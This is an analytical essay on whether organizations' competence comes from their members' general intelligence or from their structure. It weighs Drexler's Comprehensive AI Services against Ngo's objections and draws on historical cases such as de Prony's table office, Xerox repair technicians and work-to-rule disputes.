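# Does an organization's competence come from the general intelligence of its members?

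## The claim, the objection and what could decide between them

Firms, hospitals and government departments regularly get things done that none of their members could do alone. A hospital treats more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors can, and no single engineer could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. Organizational competence is what an organization can reliably get done, measured by its results. Some of this competence comes from the members, who learn new jobs and notice when something looks wrong. General intelligence, or generality for short, is their ability to learn and carry out many different tasks, including ones nobody prepared them for. Some of the competence comes from structure, which is the division of work, rules, records, tools, checks and lines of authority that remain when members change.

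AI researchers care how far an organization's competence depends on its members' general intelligence. If structure can turn members with narrow abilities into an organization with broad ones, engineers might build broadly capable AI out of limited parts in the same way. But human organizations are no evidence for this if their structure works only because generalists staff them.

### Drexler's argument from organizations

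The best-known version of the hope comes from the engineer Eric Drexler. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which each service is an AI system that performs a bounded task with bounded resources, such as translating a text or recognizing a face. Much earlier writing on advanced AI had pictured a single agent that plans and acts across every kind of task in pursuit of its own goals. In Drexler's model, no single service has to do everything. One of the services develops new ones, so the collection can come to cover every task, including those nobody has automated yet.

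Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and the services as tiles laid over it. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap is a service that nobody has developed yet. Services that build other services are very large tiles, but they take longer to respond and need a fuller description of the task. To send each task to the right service, Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as long lists of numbers, arranged so that similar items lie close together, and picking the services nearest to the task.

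Drexler thinks that breadth can come from narrower parts, partly because human organizations already achieve superhuman competence by dividing knowledge and labour. He attributes this division only partly to the limits of human minds. Organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations depend on one another very little. People can therefore learn them separately and at the same time, and merging the daily work would bring little benefit even to a mind with room for all of it. Whoever coordinates a chemical plant needs only a little of what the chemists and accountants know. Drexler argues that a single opaque system that did all these jobs would have to reproduce the division of labour inside itself, where nobody could see it.

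He adds an example from machine learning, a translation system in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few "experts" chosen from thousands of small networks. The networks all had the same design, but during training each came to specialize in a particular aspect of grammar or meaning. The method allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. This is decent evidence that specialization helps, but weaker evidence for assembling a broad system from parts that engineers build and understand one by one, because the networks learned together and nobody decided which would do what.

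In later essays, Drexler based his argument less on what the parts can do and more on how people arrange them. In what he calls open agencies, generative models propose many plans, other systems criticize and compare them, and task-focused agents carry out the steps under schedules and budgets while monitors report back. His retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, draws explicitly on how people organize large undertakings. Planning teams generate options, decision-makers choose among them, and operating units do bounded pieces of the work. Spacecraft reach the Moon this way, even though no single person understands everything involved.

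In the essay on open agencies, Drexler also concedes that large, arbitrarily capable AI models could in principle hold every role, because his framework describes roles without specifying what fills them. "Division of labor does not imply division of competence," he writes. This changes the argument, since a system whose abilities are not limited can hold a bounded role, meaning a job with a limited task and limited information and authority. In 2019 he had instead emphasized "the expertise of relatively narrow AI components".

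Later events pointed in the same direction. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, published more than four years after the 2019 report, criticizes the report for neglecting foundation models, the large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. In 2019, Drexler could still write that generality was a challenge and not a default. Today one language model translates, writes code and answers medical questions, and a company that wants a translation service can get one by instructing a general model.

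So two theses now share one name. The first is that arranging narrow parts can produce broad competence, and the second is that a good arrangement can keep parts of any ability under control. Organizations are evidence about both, but accepting the thesis about control does not commit anyone to the thesis about competence. The objection from human generality applies to the thesis about competence.

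The thesis about competence matters for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. If generality has to be inside one learned system, people have to make a huge network safe without being able to fully interpret its workings. If generality can come from how the parts are arranged, people can inspect which part received which task, what it passed on, what resources it could use and what checked its work. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute challenged this hope in 2022. He wrote that if AI is split into services, either the services miss the heart of intelligence and do not matter, or one of them ends up with enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. He offered this as his expectation, without a full argument, and it relies heavily on the vague phrase "the heart of intelligence". Still, if he is right, people could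 inspect the arrangement but not the part that matters most for safety.

### The objection

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the services model with Drexler at length, gave a more detailed reply in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services would be able to replace humans at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that was superhuman at nearly everything. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding law as lawyers do. But he doubted whether the strongest AI would eventually take the form of services.

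He reasoned that humans are our only example of general intelligence so far, and that they are whole individuals with open-ended goals, so it was reasonable to expect general AI to look similar. This argument rests on a single case, and evolution produced that case under a constraint that engineers do not face, since every organism has to survive as a unit. Scott Alexander, the blogger behind Slate Star Codex, illustrates this weakness in *Book Review*, his 2019 review of Drexler. One human body can run, lift and fight, but people built the car, the crane and the gun for these jobs, and each does its job better than the body does.

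Ngo's point about shared faculties is harder to answer. People use most of the same faculties for most of what they do, whether they are repairing engines or negotiating contracts. If many services need similar faculties, building those faculties once and sharing them will probably take fewer resources than building them separately for each service. Ngo argues that if the shared system can also learn new tasks as quickly as people do, it has become the general system that the services were supposed to make unnecessary. The success of foundation models fits this reasoning well.

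Ngo summed up his objections as a dilemma. The more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make sure that it is safe by itself, but the weaker each service is, the harder it is to combine the services into something that can compete with a unified agent. He also doubted that complex tasks divide cleanly, and suspected that whatever combines the services would itself need a broad understanding of the world. An organization of narrow parts can therefore work and still fail to compete. Weak parts in a clever arrangement might do everything a general system does, but at ten times the cost, and then hardly anyone would use them.

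The step from individuals to firms and bureaucracies appears most plainly in two texts on a related question, whether corporations already count as superintelligences. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, argues in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* that corporations have "all the same general intelligence capabilities that human beings have" because they consist of human beings. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the alignment reference work Arbital, likewise says that corporations can deploy general intelligence "in virtue of being composed of humans". Neither text replies to Drexler, but their premise, combined with Ngo's points, leads to a serious objection to the whole analogy.

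The objection is that every organization in the historical record had human beings in its roles. Each of them brought language, common sense, some idea of what the organization was for, and the capacity to learn. Written procedures never cover everything, and people fill the gaps, usually without recording that they did, so the surviving documents make the structure look more complete than it was. An organization chart describes how generalists divide work among themselves, and we can't assume that the same structure would work with anything else in those roles. The Moon landing shows what a very large number of general intelligences can do when organized, but it provides no evidence about organized narrow intelligences.

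Alexander raises a related worry about tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. For these, people rely on something like common sense, which they presumably have because they understand thousands of domains, "from gardening to ballistics". As he reports it, Drexler agrees that some work will need systems that reason across many domains and learn as they work, but replies that such a system would still be a service and need not be an agent. Drexler may well be right about agency, but such a service is a generalist in a bounded role, so at least for these tasks he gives up the claim that narrow parts are enough.

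Supporters of the objection can also point to tasks where organizing adds little to what the best member could do alone. Arbital describes a hypothetical company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010. The company could pick out its strongest player, but it would probably not play far above that player's level, so it would lose to the world champion. In a real chess match, Garry Kasparov beat a worldwide team that cooperated over the internet. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* makes a similar guess, that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

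Miles tried to quantify this with a small simulation. Each person proposes an idea whose quality follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the group keeps the best proposal. He reports an average of about 107 for two people, about 125 for a hundred and about 135 for a thousand. (The bell curve he describes should give about 111, 150 and 165, but the returns diminish either way.) He acknowledges that the model favors groups, because it assumes that members' ideas are independent and that the group always recognizes the best one. Where recognizing a good idea takes nearly as much skill as having it, the ability of the people who decide limits how well the organization can do.

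These examples show that results can depend on members' ability, but they show less about whether that ability must be general. Kasparov's advantage was extraordinary strength at chess, and the computer programs that have since overtaken human players can do nothing but play chess. "Able" can mean very good at something or good at many things, and people arguing about organizations can switch between these meanings without anyone noticing.

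### Three claims inside the objection

Much of the objection's force comes from treating three claims as one: that every role is held by someone with general intelligence, that the role uses that general intelligence, and that the organization's results depend on it. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

Nearly every organization in history has filled its roles with generalists, and it could hardly have done otherwise. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* notes, as a limit on the analogy with AI, that an individual human cannot easily be separated into cognitive modules. An employer who wanted only a clerk's ability to compare signatures had to hire the whole clerk. Offices would be full of generalists whether every job needed general intelligence or none did, so their presence is very weak evidence either way, even though it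 sounds like the most damaging observation for Drexler.

Whether a role uses a person's general intelligence depends on the job and can change over time. A toll collector may speak two languages and run a football club at weekends without using either skill at work. But the same collector needed general abilities in the first week to follow a supervisor's explanation and work out what the unusual cases had in common. Drexler emphasizes this difference in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, remarking that we call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. Learning and doing are intertwined in people, whereas an AI developer can train a model, freeze it and then put it to work. So a job might need a lot of general ability while someone learns it and very little afterwards, until the job changes.

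How often an organization's members use general intelligence does not show how much its results depend on it. A clerk who rewrites every clumsy form letter with tact and imagination is using general intelligence, but the customers might have received the same payments without it. Intelligence that is rarely used can also matter a great deal. Suppose an office handles a thousand cases, and its written procedure settles 995 of them correctly but does not cover the other five or handles them wrongly. If a mistake on one of those five does no more harm than a mistake on an ordinary case, an office with no general intelligence would lose half a percent of its results. If one such mistake can blow up the plant, the office could lose everything, although the number of cases that need general intelligence is the same.

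Watching someone do a routinized job, or forbidding staff to depart from the rule book, can show something about how much general intelligence the role uses. But to find out what the results depend on, someone has to run a substitution test, which means replacing the person in the role, leaving the structure as it was and measuring any change in the results.

### Why there is no single share

Even many tests may not let us say what percentage of an organization's competence comes from its people and what percentage from its structure. An invented example shows why. Suppose an office can have limited or able members and a weak or strong structure, and that each combination settles the following number of cases correctly per day.

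| | Weak structure | Strong structure |
|---|---|---|
| Limited members | 10 | 30 |
| Able members | 40 | 90 |

Strengthening the structure adds 20 cases if the members are limited and 50 if they are able. Replacing limited members with able ones adds 30 cases under weak structure and 60 under strong structure. If the two improvements worked independently, an office with both would settle 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 cases, but it settles 90. The extra 30 come from an interaction between ability and structure, meaning that the effect of each depends on the other.

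How much of the full gain, from 10 to 90, is credited to structure depends on the order of the changes. If the office reorganized first and hired better people later, a historian would credit structure with 20 of the 80 cases, a quarter. If it hired first and reorganized later, structure would get credit for 50 of the 80, well over half. Averaging over the two orders gives 35 for structure and 45 for ability. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and here it splits the extra 30 cases evenly between structure and ability. It is a fair enough convention for sharing credit, but it does not describe any change a manager could make, because reorganizing this office adds either 20 cases or 50, depending on who works there.

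Researchers with the same four numbers could also reach opposite conclusions about whom good management helps most, depending on whether they measure the gain in cases or in proportion. Strong structure adds 50 cases for able members and 20 for limited ones, but it triples the output of limited members and only a little more than doubles that of able members.

The figure that matters for Drexler's thesis about competence is the one for limited members in a strong structure, not the share. If that figure is 30, good organization triples what limited members achieve but still leaves them behind a disorganized group of able ones. If it is 85, combining narrow parts looks like a practical way to build a broad system. If it is 10, the structure does nothing for limited members, which would mean that the office has an ability floor, a minimum ability that its roles require before the structure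 works. All three versions of the table have the same bottom row, which is where almost all human organizations fall.

### Two traps in reading the evidence

Because of that last fact, a comparison between organizations can miss how much their results depend on their members' generality. If a hundred offices all have able members, and their results range from 40 to 90 according to their structure, an analyst will find that structure explains all the differences and generality explains none, since generality doesn't vary. That finding is correct, but if the best office replaced its able members with limited ones, its results would fall from 90 to 30. Similarly, oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned down and another didn't, even though the fire couldn't have happened without it.

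Experiments on groups have the same difficulty. AI Impacts summarizes a 1932 study by Shaw in which groups of four solved many more reasoning problems than individuals did. On the hardest problems, which nobody solved, most of the suggestions that a group rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had spotted the error. Mutual checking may therefore be a large part of what a group adds. But the checkers were people, each able to understand an unfamiliar problem and see what was wrong with someone else's answer. The experiment doesn't show whether checkers without general intelligence would have caught the same mistakes, so a critic of Drexler who assumes they would have missed them is also guessing.

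People also sometimes mistake staff turnover for proof that competence lies in an organization's structure. A firm that loses all its founding employees over thirty years and carries on much as before did not depend on those particular employees. But each departing generalist was replaced by another, who could ask colleagues how things worked, make sense of an out-of-date manual and learn what the manual left out. No role was ever filled by an occupant without that general ability, so the firm's survival doesn't show that its structure would be enough on its own.

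Filling a role with a narrow device that performs only the listed task is a much harsher test. Even if the organization still does well, nearby colleagues may have quietly taken over the exceptions, in which case it still relies on general intelligence, but in other roles. The same caution applies to AI systems. Replacing a large language model with a smaller one changes the level of ability in a role, but both models can read an unfamiliar instruction and attempt it. If large general models fill every role in one of Drexler's open agencies, success at everything its designers ask of it would not show whether narrow components could have done the work.

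## Examining a routinized job: how much judgement it needs

Before replacing the person in a job, an analyst can check how much of the job seems to need judgement. She lists the tasks and marks which ones have a complete written procedure. Then she counts the exceptions, meaning cases that the procedure does not cover or handles wrongly, and records who settled each one and how. She can list and mark the tasks from the manual alone, but to find the exceptions she has to watch people work or go through finished cases, because the manual does not record them.

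Here is an invented result for a clerk who pays suppliers' invoices.

| Task | Complete procedure? | Exceptions per 1,000 invoices | Who settles them | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match invoice to order | Yes | 40 | Clerk | Searches files, phones the supplier |
| Check price and tax | Yes | 15 | Clerk | Looks up a second rule |
| Approve payment | Up to a spending limit | 20 | Supervisor | Decides whether the purchase made sense |

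The last column matters most. A clerk who finds a price in a foreign currency and looks up the rule for exchange rates is using one procedure to fill a gap in another, which a simple device could also do. A clerk who phones a supplier and works out from his muddled account which order he means needs language and some idea of how other businesses keep their records. Spotting a forged signature may take years of practice, but it is a narrow skill, even if the clerk can't explain how she does it. So an exception shows that the written procedure was incomplete, but only some exceptions show that the job needs general intelligence.

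### Jobs with almost nothing left to judge

The best historical case for structure is an office that made mathematical tables in Paris in the 1790s. The new metric system divided the right angle decimally, which made the existing trigonometric tables useless. Gaspard de Prony, director of the national land survey, had to replace them with the largest and most accurate set ever made. He recalled in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, a talk from 1824, that he could not expect to live long enough to finish by the old methods. Then he opened Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* at the chapter on pin-making and decided to manufacture logarithms the way pins were manufactured.

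The English mathematician Charles Babbage made the office famous in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). Five or six eminent mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people who knew mathematics well turned the formulas into starting numbers and instructions. Between 60 and 80 computers, as people who calculated were then called, did the rest using only addition and subtraction.

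Babbage explains the trick with a table of squares: 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. The gaps between neighbouring squares are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each gap is 2 larger than the one before. So a computer who receives the numbers 1, 3 and 2 can extend the table for as long as she likes using only addition, without knowing what a square is. She adds 3 to 1 to get the next square, 4, and 2 to 3 to get the next gap, 5. Adding 5 to 4 gives 9, the gap after that is 7, and adding 7 to 9 gives 16.

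For logarithms, repeated subtraction never produces an exactly constant number, but over a short stretch of the table one column of differences changes so little that the computers could treat it as constant. According to de Prony, the planning group filled in the top line of each hundred-line sheet and the computers filled in the other 99, at a rate of 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions per person per day. The finished tables contained about 2.3 million numbers, of which at most 1% came directly from formulas. Two teams did all the calculations separately so that the planners could compare the results.

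Babbage reports that nine-tenths of the computers knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more. De Prony remembered that the cleanest sheets came from those with "the most limited intelligence". If that is right, the job did not use the computers' general intelligence, which may even have made their work worse. In an 1822 letter about the calculating engine he was designing, Babbage estimated that a machine could take over the third group's work entirely and cut the staff from 96 to 12.

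Babbage also saw that an employer would want jobs like these because dividing the work lets him buy exactly as much skill as each step needs. He calculated that pins would cost three and three-quarter times as much if the best-paid worker in the pin workshop did every step, even at the same speed. A parliamentary committee heard that watchmaking had 102 separate branches, and that only the watch-finisher, who put the parts together, could work in any branch but his own.

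The real table office was less orderly than the famous account of it. Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, compared that account with the surviving manuscripts and payrolls. De Prony wrote of 60 to 80 computers in 1801 and of 150 to 200 in 1832, but there were probably never more than 20 or 25. If the two upper groups were as large as Babbage thought, people with mathematical training made up at least about a third of the office, rather than about a sixth. Roegel also lists the signatures of fifteen computers from the tables of logarithms. Four of them appear on a 1795 payroll as geographers, and presumably could do more than add and subtract.

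Even the additions left the computers something to decide. Each column of differences had more decimal places than the column it fed into, so they had to round. They usually rounded before adding, but on some sheets they carried an extra digit and rounded later, which was more accurate. Roegel found no clear rule for this and thinks some computers may have acted on their own initiative. He also found that the two copies of the tables share most of their errors and oddities. Separate teams were unlikely to make the same odd choices by chance, so when the copies disagreed, someone probably had one of them redone until they matched.

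Still, deciding when to round is a very narrow kind of judgement. The table office remains good evidence that people in limited roles can accomplish a lot within a careful structure, at least in arithmetic, where a planner can foresee nearly every case. But the planners included some of the best mathematicians in France, and nobody has suggested that people who could only add could have done the planning.

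### Rules, routines and scripts

Most office work is less tidy than calculating logarithms, but the sociologist Max Weber made the general case for rule-bound administration in *Economy and Society* (1922). In the bureaucracy he describes, each office has a fixed area of responsibility and a place in a hierarchy, officials work from written files, and general rules tell them how to treat each kind of case. The office continues when its holder leaves. Weber thought that such an organization outperformed older forms of administration, which depended on personal favour or tradition, much as a machine outperforms hand production. He also discussed the image of a judge as a vending machine that takes in papers and fees and gives out verdicts. He remarked that lawyers angrily rejected this image, perhaps because a thoroughly bureaucratic court would come rather close to it.

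However, Weber expected his officials, unlike de Prony's computers, to have specialist training. He thought that much of their power came from knowledge they picked up on the job, which outsiders could not easily check. His bureaucracy is also what he called an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model to compare with real offices. It explains how rules could make an organization reliable, but Weber did not count how often real officials had to go beyond them.

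In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that a firm stores most of its working knowledge in routines, which are patterns of action it repeats without working them out afresh. Each member knows a set of responses and uses one when a message arrives, such as an order form, a shout from a colleague or the clock reaching five. The result becomes a message to somebody else. No member has to understand the whole pattern, and the firm retains its knowledge of how to make its product by continuing to make it.

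This is more favourable to Drexler than it may first appear, because some of the knowledge is in the connections between members. But Nelson and Winter did not think anyone could write all of it down. They modelled routines on individual skills, such as driving, which people use without being able to state the rules they follow. A member also has to recognize which message has arrived, and real messages are often incomplete or badly worded. A routine can therefore survive gradual staff turnover but disappear if everyone leaves at once.

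A fast-food counter is closer to the table office. For *Fast Food, Fast Talk* (1993), the sociologist Robin Leidner trained and worked at a McDonald's. Workers there served each customer in six steps: greet the customer, take the order, assemble it, present it, take the payment, and thank the customer and invite them back. Managers prescribed much of the wording. The till had a key for each product and added up the bill, and timers and measuring devices in the kitchen removed most decisions about cooking. A teenager with no experience could learn one station quickly and then move to the next.

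Most of what the six steps left out was dealing with customers. Leidner saw workers soften or vary the script so that they didn't sound like robots, stay polite to people who insulted them, and handle orders that didn't fit the menu. Managers stepped in when something went wrong. But customers also did a good part of the work. They knew how to queue, what to call the food and when to have their money ready, and a customer who didn't know could watch the person in front. So some of the general intelligence that kept the counter running was the customers', and an analyst who examined only the staff would miss it.

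Leidner also studied an insurance company that trained its salespeople to recite a script almost word for word. They also memorized lines for getting back to the script when a customer interrupted. Structure can therefore take over work that used to need judgement, but here it works only for interruptions someone has anticipated.

### What people did that the procedures left out

The most detailed evidence for the objection comes from two researchers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, who watched people do jobs that looked routine on paper. Suchman (1983), in *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, recorded conversations in an accounting office that paid a large company's suppliers. The seven-step procedure began when the purchasing department sent the office a copy of an order, which the office filed until the goods and the invoice arrived. A clerk then matched the three documents,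 checked the prices, quantities and tax, paid the bill if everything agreed, and filed the papers behind a copy of the cheque.

In the case Suchman describes, a supplier sent an overdue invoice for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The original order was missing. The receiving department had marked all eight items as delivered, but the file of paid invoices showed payment only for items 3 and 8. The supplier said that paying for items 6 and 7 would complete the order. That left four items that had apparently been delivered and never paid for, but for which no money was owed.

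The clerk and her supervisor searched the files together. The clerk then noticed that the invoice for item 8 was only the second page of a longer one. It listed three units for $156 and $117 in tax, far too much tax for those goods alone. She concluded that the missing first page covered items 1, 2, 4 and 5, and that the office had already paid for them. This explained why the supplier called the new invoice the last one, and why two packing slips were attached to the delivery record. The supervisor told her to phone the supplier, promise payment for items 6 and 7, and ask for the missing page.

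Afterwards, the file would contain a complete, orderly set of documents, and an auditor could reasonably take it as evidence that the office had followed the seven steps. Suchman stresses that the staff were not faking anything. In her view, a procedure specifies what the finished record should look like, and the staff work out how to produce it in each case. So the better the staff's judgement, the more routine the records look, as the objection would predict.

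The clerk seems to have used more than a narrow skill, since she had to combine arithmetic with a supplier's remark on the phone and guess how a page might go missing. But Suchman picked one troublesome case to make her point and did not count how many invoices went through without trouble. If 999 in every 1,000 did, the office could have given the matching to a machine and kept one clerk for the rest. Accounting software now does much of this matching by comparing the order, the delivery record and the invoice, and it sends mismatches to a person.

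In the second study, the anthropologist Julian Orr took Xerox's training course and then went out on calls with the technicians who repaired its copiers. He published the results as *Talking About Machines* (1996). Xerox gave the technicians manuals built as decision trees, in which each test led to another test or to a part to replace. Brand recounts in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* that the manuals were meant to lead a technician to the repair without requiring much understanding of the machine. Orr thought that managers also wanted this design because it would let them hire cheaper staff.

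The trees failed, for example, when there was a short circuit in a dicorotron, one of four parts that controlled the electric fields used in copying. Xerox had fitted a new circuit board that no longer burned out when this happened. Instead, the copier shut down and displayed E053, the code for a tripped circuit breaker, which could have many causes. The manual's entry for E053 listed several components to replace, but not dicorotrons. Two technicians spent four hours on one such machine. They eventually ran it through enough failures that a second code, F066, also appeared, and the manual's entry for that code led them to the dead dicorotron.

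Technicians told each other stories like this over meals, and the next person to see E053 could then find the fault quickly. Orr saw them do many other things that no decision tree included. One technician began a call by searching the bin for spoiled copies, and worked out from them that the customer had reported the wrong fault. About half of all problems came from the way customers used the machines, so technicians taught customers to load paper and describe a breakdown. Much of the diagnosis depended on touch and sound, which are hard to convey in writing. In a review of the book, *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr*, Geiger (2008) adds that novices used the manuals, but other technicians used them only as a last resort.

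Intelligence helped little without this local knowledge. Brand retells how Suchman filmed two distinguished scientists, the linguist Ronald Kaplan and the artificial intelligence pioneer Allen Newell, trying to copy an article on a supposedly user-friendly Xerox machine. After more than an hour and a half, they still had not succeeded. A Xerox manager who saw the film angrily asked whether the two had come from the loading dock. The technicians' competence came from general ability, years of experience and colleagues they could ask, and Orr's study can't separate the effects of these.

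Some of their knowledge did fit into a structure once somebody wrote it down. According to daily.dev's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, a summary of Brand's chapter, Xerox later built a database of fixes contributed by technicians. It reduced service costs by 5 to 10% and eventually reached all 25,000 technicians. An instruction to keep running a machine with code E053 until F066 appears requires no detective work from the next reader. But new faults kept appearing, and someone had to solve each one before there was anything to write. (Who keeps routines in repair is a question for a later section.)

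### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognize a friend's face among thousands but can't say how. The economist David Autor applied the idea to automation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). A traditional programmer has to state every step of a task, so the steps people know only tacitly are hard to automate. Autor's examples include cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph. An office manual, too, can include only what people can state, which would explain why the copier manuals left out what a failing machine sounds like.

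What a manual leaves out need not be general intelligence, because tacit knowledge can be very narrow. A network trained only to recognize birds does so without anyone writing down the rules, and it can do nothing else. Autor named machine learning as one way around Polanyi's paradox, because a machine can learn from examples what nobody can explain to it. Language models now write persuasive paragraphs too, although they are general systems. The other way around the paradox is to simplify the surroundings, as when a warehouse company rearranges its building to suit robots.

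Tacit skill is therefore weaker evidence for the objection than the accounting clerk's detective work. Someone may need only a trained ear to hear that a roller is worn, but they have to connect previously unrelated facts to realize that a misleading error code comes from a recent change to a circuit board.

### How rare exceptions add up

The observers of routine and the observers of judgement may be describing the same offices. Suppose that each case passes through ten steps, and that each step meets an exception in 3% of cases, independently of the others. The chance that a case gets through all ten without trouble is 0.97 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 0.74. The chance of at least one exception is therefore

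1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26.

When a case goes through ten steps and 97% of steps are routine, about 26% of cases meet an exception. Someone who does one of the ten jobs all day could truthfully call it dull and predictable, but a manager who follows cases from start to finish would see more than one in four leave the written procedure. If cases had fifty steps, about 78% of them would.

The share of cases that meet an exception depends a good deal on the assumption of independence. It could be as low as 3% if the same awkward cases cause trouble at every step, or as high as 30% if no case meets more than one exception. Real offices probably have some clustering, since a supplier who loses one document is likely to lose others, but an analyst can find out how much only by following individual cases through all the steps.

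Exceptions also take up more time than their number suggests. If 97% of cases are routine and take one minute each, and the other 3% are exceptions that take twenty minutes each, then 1,000 cases require 970 minutes of routine work and 600 minutes of sorting out exceptions. Judgement therefore takes up 38% of the working time.

Not every role needs a generalist, since an office could let ten narrow devices handle the ten steps and pass every exception to a few capable people. But something has to notice the exceptions. De Prony's office could catch errors of calculation mechanically, because the last number in each run of additions had to agree closely with the next starting value, which came from a formula. A computer who understood nothing could still see that two numbers disagreed. Suchman's office learned of the problem when the supplier complained. With the copiers, the manual's entry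 for E053 pointed to the wrong parts, and a device that followed it would have kept replacing them.

### How this test misleads

People who examine a job from above tend to see the written procedure. Brown and Duguid (1991), in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, observe that organizations rely on manuals, training programmes and job descriptions to understand work, although the work usually differs fundamentally from what these describe. After Orr reported his findings, many people at Xerox headquarters thought he had shown how much paid time the technicians wasted on chatting. De Prony was proud of his method, which gave him reason to make his office sound simple, and his estimates of the office's size grew over the years.

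The people who do the job may overstate how much judgement it needs. Technicians earned their reputations by solving hard problems and telling colleagues about it, and Orr notes that their stories were never about routine maintenance. An analyst who relied on interviews would hear about the four-hour hunt for a dicorotron but not about the many calls that ended with cleaning the machine and replacing a part. Employees who fear for their jobs or want a higher grade also have a reason to stress their discretion, meaning their freedom to depart from the written procedure or fill in its gaps. Counting a random sample of finished cases avoids some of this bias, but it misses problems the staff fixed without recording them. A work-to-rule, in which employees do only what the rules require, can reveal some of those unrecorded fixes.

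Even a perfect count of exceptions would show only how people do the job now, not whether the result depends on their judgement. Telephone operators helped callers in many ways, yet automatic exchanges connected calls without understanding anything. An employer can also change the work so that the exceptions stop happening. Xerox's customers kept loading paper with the curl facing the wrong way, and explaining this tactfully to an irritated office manager took social skill. A paper tray that worked whichever way the paper curled would have made that skill unnecessary.

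## Removing discretion: what happens when people follow only the rules

An organization can keep the same people in the same jobs but forbid them to use their own judgement, or let them see only a small piece of the work. If they try as hard as before and less gets done, the loss must come from what they can no longer decide or know. An analyst can learn more about what the results depend on this way than by counting exceptions, because the analyst can see what happens when nobody is free to deal with them.

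### Working to rule

Trade unions have roughly tested this for more than a century by organizing work-to-rules. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott gives the example of Paris taxi drivers, who could stop the city's traffic by all obeying the traffic regulations at once. He thought formal rules work only because people keep supplementing them and sometimes ignore them.

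American air traffic controllers had to keep planes a minimum distance apart, usually three miles near an airport, but at busy times they often let planes fly closer together when they thought it was safe. In July 1968 their new organization, PATCO, began "Operation Air Safety", in which members kept strictly to the official distances. On 19 July, more than 1,900 aircraft were delayed around New York, some for as long as three hours.

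A controller who keeps planes three miles apart works as hard as one who doesn't, so idleness probably explains little of the delay. But New York's airports were already overloaded that summer, and the next year the government capped hourly flights at five of the country's busiest airports, so some of the delays would have happened anyway. Delays also don't measure safety. The controllers' usual practice landed more planes, presumably at some extra risk of collision.

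Judging when a smaller gap is safe is a narrow skill, and some of it could be written into the rules. The Federal Aviation Administration now lets controllers space planes 2.5 miles apart on final approach at airports that meet certain conditions, such as planes clearing the runway quickly. The delays of 1968 are therefore good evidence that controllers' discretion was useful under the rules of the time. But as with every test that removes discretion, they don't rule out that better rules could have worked as well.

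Most work-to-rules also involve more than the loss of workers' judgement. In April 1972, Britain's rail unions told their members to follow British Rail's rulebook strictly, but also to refuse overtime and rest-day work. The timetable depended on overtime, so trains would have stopped running even if the rulebook had been perfect. The government took the unions to court, and the Court of Appeal ruled that employees break their contracts if they obey instructions in a wholly unreasonable way in order to disrupt the service.

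The judges noticed that staff who want to cause trouble use their judgement to find the most damaging reading of each rule. This could skew the test, because a simple device following the same rules might do less harm. The test can also err in the other direction, because a controller working to rule will still do something sensible if two planes are about to collide.

A dispute at Caterpillar, which makes bulldozers and other heavy machines, produced a better measurement. It lasted from 1991 to 1998, and for part of that time the workers worked to rule. As Scott tells it, they went back to the engineers' official procedures, knowing that these were slower and gave worse results than the methods they had worked out on the job. In *Labour Unrest and the Quality of Production* (2008), the economist Alexandre Mas found that used machines from the affected plants sold for about 5% less than comparable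 machines built where there was no dispute. But the dispute also involved two strikes, replacement workers and much anger, so the 5% reflects more than lost judgement.

Anger can hurt performance without any change in the rules. In an earlier study, *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* (2006), Mas looked at New Jersey towns where an arbitrator had to choose between the police union's pay offer and the employer's. Police cleared about 12% more crimes per resident after winning than after losing. Both groups had the same rules and discretion, and the losers presumably just tried less hard.

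Records of individual cases could help separate the two causes. If staff have withdrawn effort, even the simplest cases should take longer. If they have only stopped using judgement, simple cases should take the usual time while exceptions pile up or are handled wrongly. Employers in a dispute rarely publish such records, so work-to-rule remains good evidence that discretion matters but poor evidence of how much it matters.

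### Plans fixed before the work starts

Online labour markets allow a fairer test, because people who have just accepted a job have no quarrel with the employer. Researchers have used these markets to try out workflows, which split a project into tasks and specify in advance who does each one and what they pass on. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014), Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues proposed hiring experts into "flash teams", which work through a sequence of linked tasks with help from software.

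On a narrow project, the fixed plan helped a lot. Retelny describes a controlled experiment in which 22 experts formed six teams to turn a napkin sketch into a web design. Some teams followed a workflow. The others had the same software but only a single 13-hour block of time, which they could organize as they liked. The workflow teams needed an average of 13 hours and 2 minutes of work, compared with 23 hours and 47 minutes for the self-managed teams. Even the slowest workflow team used fewer hours than the fastest self-managed one. Six teams is a small sample, but taking away discretion over the plan does not seem to have done harm here. The workers still had discretion within each task, since nobody had written down how to design a good page.

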